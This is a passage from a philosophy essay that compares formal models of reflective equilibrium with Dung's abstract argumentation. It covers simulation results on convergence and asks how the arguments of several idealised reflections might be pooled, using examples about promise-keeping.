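| s3: Rich people should give money away when that does the most good. | true | no view |
| s4: It is right to break a lunch promise when that does the most good. | true | false |
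| s5: It is wrong to break a promise when keeping it does the most good. | true | true |
| s6: It is wrong to break a deathbed promise even when breaking it does the most good. | false | true |
| s7: It is wrong to break a promise out of laziness. | no view | true |

Suppose she starts by accepting s3 to s7. These are consistent, but neither s1 nor s2 covers them all. Two theories, {s2, s3} and {s1, s7}, tie for the best score, and the program picks one at random. If it picks {s2, s3}, the reflection goes as follows.

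| Step | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She adopts the theory {s2, s3}. | 0.970 |
| 2 | She accepts everything the theory implies, and so now denies s4. | 0.987 |
| 3 | She drops s3 from the theory, because one principle is simpler than two. | 0.991 |
| 4 | She drops s3 from her commitments, because the theory no longer implies it. | 0.992 |

She ends up as someone who would never break a promise. If the program had picked {s1, s7}, she would have ended up with s1 alone, accepting s4 and denying s6. The two outcomes have the same score, and no measure in the model ranks one above the other.

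She also gives up s3, the view about rich people, because it doesn't fit her simplest theory, although she never meets an objection to it. Under Dung's rules, by contrast, an argument that nothing attacks is always accepted. Many philosophers would defend the model here because they think an isolated moral judgement deserves less trust than one that follows from a good general principle. But a person who cares about s3 might reasonably ask for a better reason to abandon it.

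### Whether different starting points converge

Beisbart and colleagues call a state a full equilibrium if it has the highest possible score and the person accepts exactly what her theory implies. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% reached the highest possible score, and 75% of those were full equilibria.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested whether people who start with different commitments come to agree. He generated 13,000 random webs of arguments, each with seven sentences, and ran the model from two sets of starting commitments in each. About half of the 26,000 sets led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to only one, and the rest led to several because of random choices between equally good options. Among the pairs in which each set led to exactly one full equilibrium, only 27% reached the same one.

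Agreement did increase in a weaker sense. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end, although 17% of the initially compatible pairs became incompatible. The results also depended on the weights.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Same endpoint | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end |
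|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

Freivogel suggests that a preference for systematic theories produces the agreement by leaving fewer theories to choose from. This explanation seems right, but it is a weak reason to trust what people agree on, because two people who both like simple theories may converge on one that is wrong.

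He also ran the model from every possible set of starting commitments in 30 of the webs. In a typical web, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different endpoints. This answers critics who fear that the method could justify as many positions as people bring to it. But in all 30 webs, every sentence appeared in some full equilibrium and so did its negation, so the method could still justify either answer to any single question.

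*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a different model, in which each member of a community is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even so, it was surprisingly difficult for the whole community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

None of Freivogel's figures measure the effect Carlsmith describes. In the model by Beisbart and colleagues, a person considers the whole web of arguments at every step, so there is no order in which she discovers them. Freivogel points out that the path can affect the result only through random tie-breaking. The differences between his pairs come mostly from what people believed at the start.

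Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four versions of the model, including two that search only nearby alternatives at each step, which is closer to how people reflect. The results depended so much on the number of sentences and the weights that they could not say in general how well any version performs. Their appendix *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* proves this sensitivity to the weights for the two versions that measure fit with a linear function instead of a quadratic one. If account has more weight than faithfulness, every state with the highest score is a full equilibrium. If faithfulness has more weight, every such state stays as close as possible to the starting commitments. In these two versions, a small change in one weight can therefore determine whether a person revises her values or mostly keeps them.

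Another appendix, *Trivial Endpoints*, points out a flaw in the measure of systematicity, which gives the maximum score to any theory with a single principle, however little it implies. In one of the linear versions, about 8% of the highest-scoring states consisted of one commitment and one principle, compared with under 1% in the original version.

### Sentences and inferences instead of attacks

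Gregor Betz calls the web of arguments in these models a *dialectical structure*. Its basic units are sentences, whereas the points in Dung's graphs are whole arguments. An argument in a dialectical structure is a valid inference from premises to a conclusion. It only rules out accepting all the premises while denying the conclusion. A set of commitments is consistent if a person could extend it to accept or deny every sentence without accepting all of any argument's premises and denying its conclusion.

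Someone who dislikes a conclusion can therefore deny one of the premises instead. In the promise example, suppose the woman reasons that a crew is with the stranger and that she need not stay if a crew is there, so she need not stay. If she wants to stay, she can keep her commitments consistent by denying that a crew is there. She cannot do this in the argument graph, because Q (stay with the stranger) does not attack R (a crew is with the stranger). A dialectical structure can rule out this wishful thinking only if the facts are held fixed. Beisbart and colleagues suggest doing this by treating background theories as fixed assumptions.

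The two theories also differ in what a new argument can change. If the list of sentences stays the same, adding an argument to a dialectical structure can make a consistent position inconsistent, but never the reverse. In an argument graph, a new argument can restore a defeated one, as S (the crew has left) restores Q by defeating R. The theories differ in this way because Dung's covers arguments that usually hold but have exceptions, whereas Betz's arguments are valid, so people can only dispute their premises.

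Like the extensions of a finished graph, the consistent positions of a dialectical structure don't depend on the order in which anyone found the arguments. But a structure usually has a great many consistent positions, and the model needs starting commitments and weights to choose among them. Dung's rules need neither, although they may produce several extensions or leave a question undecided.

### Pooling the arguments of several reflections

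If two reflections that the same person might go through lead to different arguments, we can put all of the arguments into one graph and judge them together. The Jiminy adviser does something similar with the arguments of several parties, whereas here the parties are the person's different possible reflections. The examples that follow illustrate Dung's rules and don't come from the literature on idealised values.

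Suppose the woman starts with only P (keep the promise) and Q (stay with the stranger), which attack each other. In one reflection, she finds R. In another, she finds T, which from now on stands for the news that her friend has cancelled rather than for going home to dinner. T attacks P because there is no longer a meeting to go to, but P does not attack T.

| Arguments | Grounded extension | What she does |
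|---|---|---|
| P, Q | {} | undecided |
| P, Q, R | {P, R} | goes to her friend |
| P, Q, T | {Q, T} | stays with the stranger |
| P, Q, R, T | {R, T} | neither |

In the pooled graph, nothing attacks R or T, R defeats Q, and T defeats P, so {R, T} is the only preferred and the only stable extension. She therefore has no duty to meet a friend who isn't coming or to stay with a stranger who is being looked after, a conclusion that neither reflection gave on its own.

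She would not have found it by combining the conclusions either. A vote between the two reflections would be a tie between P and Q, and they share no conclusions. Freivogel suggests that people with compatible endpoints could take all their commitments together, but these two endpoints contradict each other. She has to pool the arguments to see that each reflection refuted the other's plan.

Pooling can even overturn a conclusion that every reflection reaches. In a version without the promise, the woman learns of Q, R and S in one reflection, and concludes that she should stay because the crew came but has left. In another reflection she knows of Q and Z, the argument that the ambulance that people saw driving away was a different one. She has heard nothing about a crew with the stranger, so Z has nothing to attack, and she again concludes that she should stay. In the pooled graph, Z defeats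 S, R then defeats Q, and the extension is {R, Z}, which means that the crew is still there and she has no reason to stay.

This affects one of Carlsmith's replies to his own worry, in which he suggests that different ways of idealising a person might converge, or at least agree on some things. It seems unlikely, for example, that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. Such agreement is reassuring if the idealised selves considered everything. But if each of them missed something different, they could all agree on a view that their combined arguments would defeat. Asking idealised advisers for their arguments, including the ones they rejected, would therefore be better than asking only for their conclusions.

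### Four ways the order can still matter

A given pooled graph gives the same result whatever order someone reflected in, but that order can affect what goes into the graph and what she does with the result.

Pooling reflections can't recover an argument that none of them found. If each reflection independently has a 20% chance of finding a particular objection, the chance that all of them miss it is 33% with five reflections and 11% with ten. But one person's reflections are unlikely to be independent, because her upbringing, her friends and her idea of what counts as a serious objection shape them all. An early argument can also end the search. For example, a woman who hears about the crew first may leave before her friend has a chance to cancel. Starting some reflections from views the person finds unattractive would help, as would having other people reflect. Stability tests like those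 the Dutch police use can then show which listed objections still matter, but they can't find objections missing from the list.

What someone already believes may also affect which attacks she recognises. Suppose she has settled on staying with the stranger before she hears about the crew. She may then see the stranger's need for company as a reason to doubt that the crew is doing its job, and draw an attack from Q back to R. The pooled graph then has two preferred extensions, {Q, T} and {R, T}, which reopens the question she had answered. Pooling also creates pairs of arguments that nobody has compared. If two reflections each contribute ten new arguments, there are 200 possible attacks between the two groups. Someone has to judge all of them, preferably without knowing which reflection each argument came from or which conclusion it helps. Where the judgements differ, she can treat the attack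 as merely possible.

Rankings of values are harder to pool. If one reflection leads her to put loyalty above kindness and another does the reverse, the same graph may give two verdicts, as it did for Hal's insulin. She could add arguments about the ranking itself, but she may need a further ranking to judge those. Carlsmith notices a similar problem with desires about desires. If Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer but also wants not to want this, it isn't obvious why the second desire should take priority just because it is about the first. A cautious policy is to rely only on verdicts that hold under every ranking she reached on reflection. That may settle less than she hoped, but it doesn't favor whichever ranking she reached first.

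Finally, if the pooled graph has several extensions, she still has to choose one or leave the matter undecided, and the order of the arguments can easily affect the result again. In the model of reflective equilibrium, when several options have equal scores, the person keeps her current theory or commitments if they are among them, and otherwise chooses at random. This rule sensibly avoids pointless changes of mind, but if the woman applied it to P and Q, she would keep whichever plan she had thought of first. As in the smart home, a tie-breaker chosen in advance would prevent this.

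### Experiences and reasons that no argument defeats

Abstract argumentation represents only arguments, and much of reflection consists of other things. Carlsmith describes Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a charity would save several lives in expectation but is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away, even though he had learned no new fact and met no new argument. In another example, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who hadn't read it would call its effect brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Such experiences change the person who judges the arguments, and she can't undo that change by drawing a graph of everything she has considered.

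People also weigh reasons that don't defeat each other. Suppose the friend hasn't cancelled and no crew has come. Most people would think the woman should stay with the stranger, but not that her promise had been refuted. She still owes her friend an explanation. Reasons can also add up. Perhaps the promise was solemn, the friend is lonely, and the woman has already broken two promises to him this year. Each of these reasons might be too weak to justify leaving the stranger, but together they might be enough, at least if the stranger's injury is minor. Under a ranking that puts the stranger's need above each of them, however, having three reasons instead of one makes no difference.

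I think the best reply concedes most of this and claims less for the method. Someone still has to weigh the reasons, but the graph can record the result as an argument that other people can attack. The woman might argue that a minor injury matters less than these three reasons taken together. A critic could reply that the injury is worse than it looks, or that two of the reasons are the same. Gradual semantics can add up the strengths of several arguments, though the total depends on how someone divides them. The duty to explain herself can be a separate argument, which holds even if she breaks the promise.

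The reply is weaker for experiences that change a person, but it still has some force. She can't combine having read the novel with not having read it, but she can write down the arguments she accepted before and after and judge them together. If the altruist she was and the egoist she became agree on the whole graph, its attacks and the semantics but still disagree about what to value, then the difference isn't due to either of them overlooking an argument in the graph.

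They can also argue about the experience itself. Carlsmith discusses a test, which he credits partly to Carl Shulman, under which persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. Someone who objects on this basis disputes that the egoist's being convinced is a reason to believe her conclusion, rather than the conclusion itself, so the objection is an undercutting attack. But as Carlsmith notes, people would also have grown attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and few think this makes their attachment to their own a mistake. The objection therefore also needs an argument for why egoism is different.

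Philosophers will disagree about any difference that remains. Someone who believes there are correct values can say that one of the two has gone wrong in a way the graph doesn't show. Carlsmith thinks a person partly creates her values by choosing, and that her idealised selves are advisers she is free to ignore. On his view, there may be no further fact about which of them she should have become. She may still have to act before she knows which view is right, and Yudkowsky's rule for spread is a reasonable guide. Under that rule, she would avoid what most of her possible future selves would regret and leave open the choices on which they differ.
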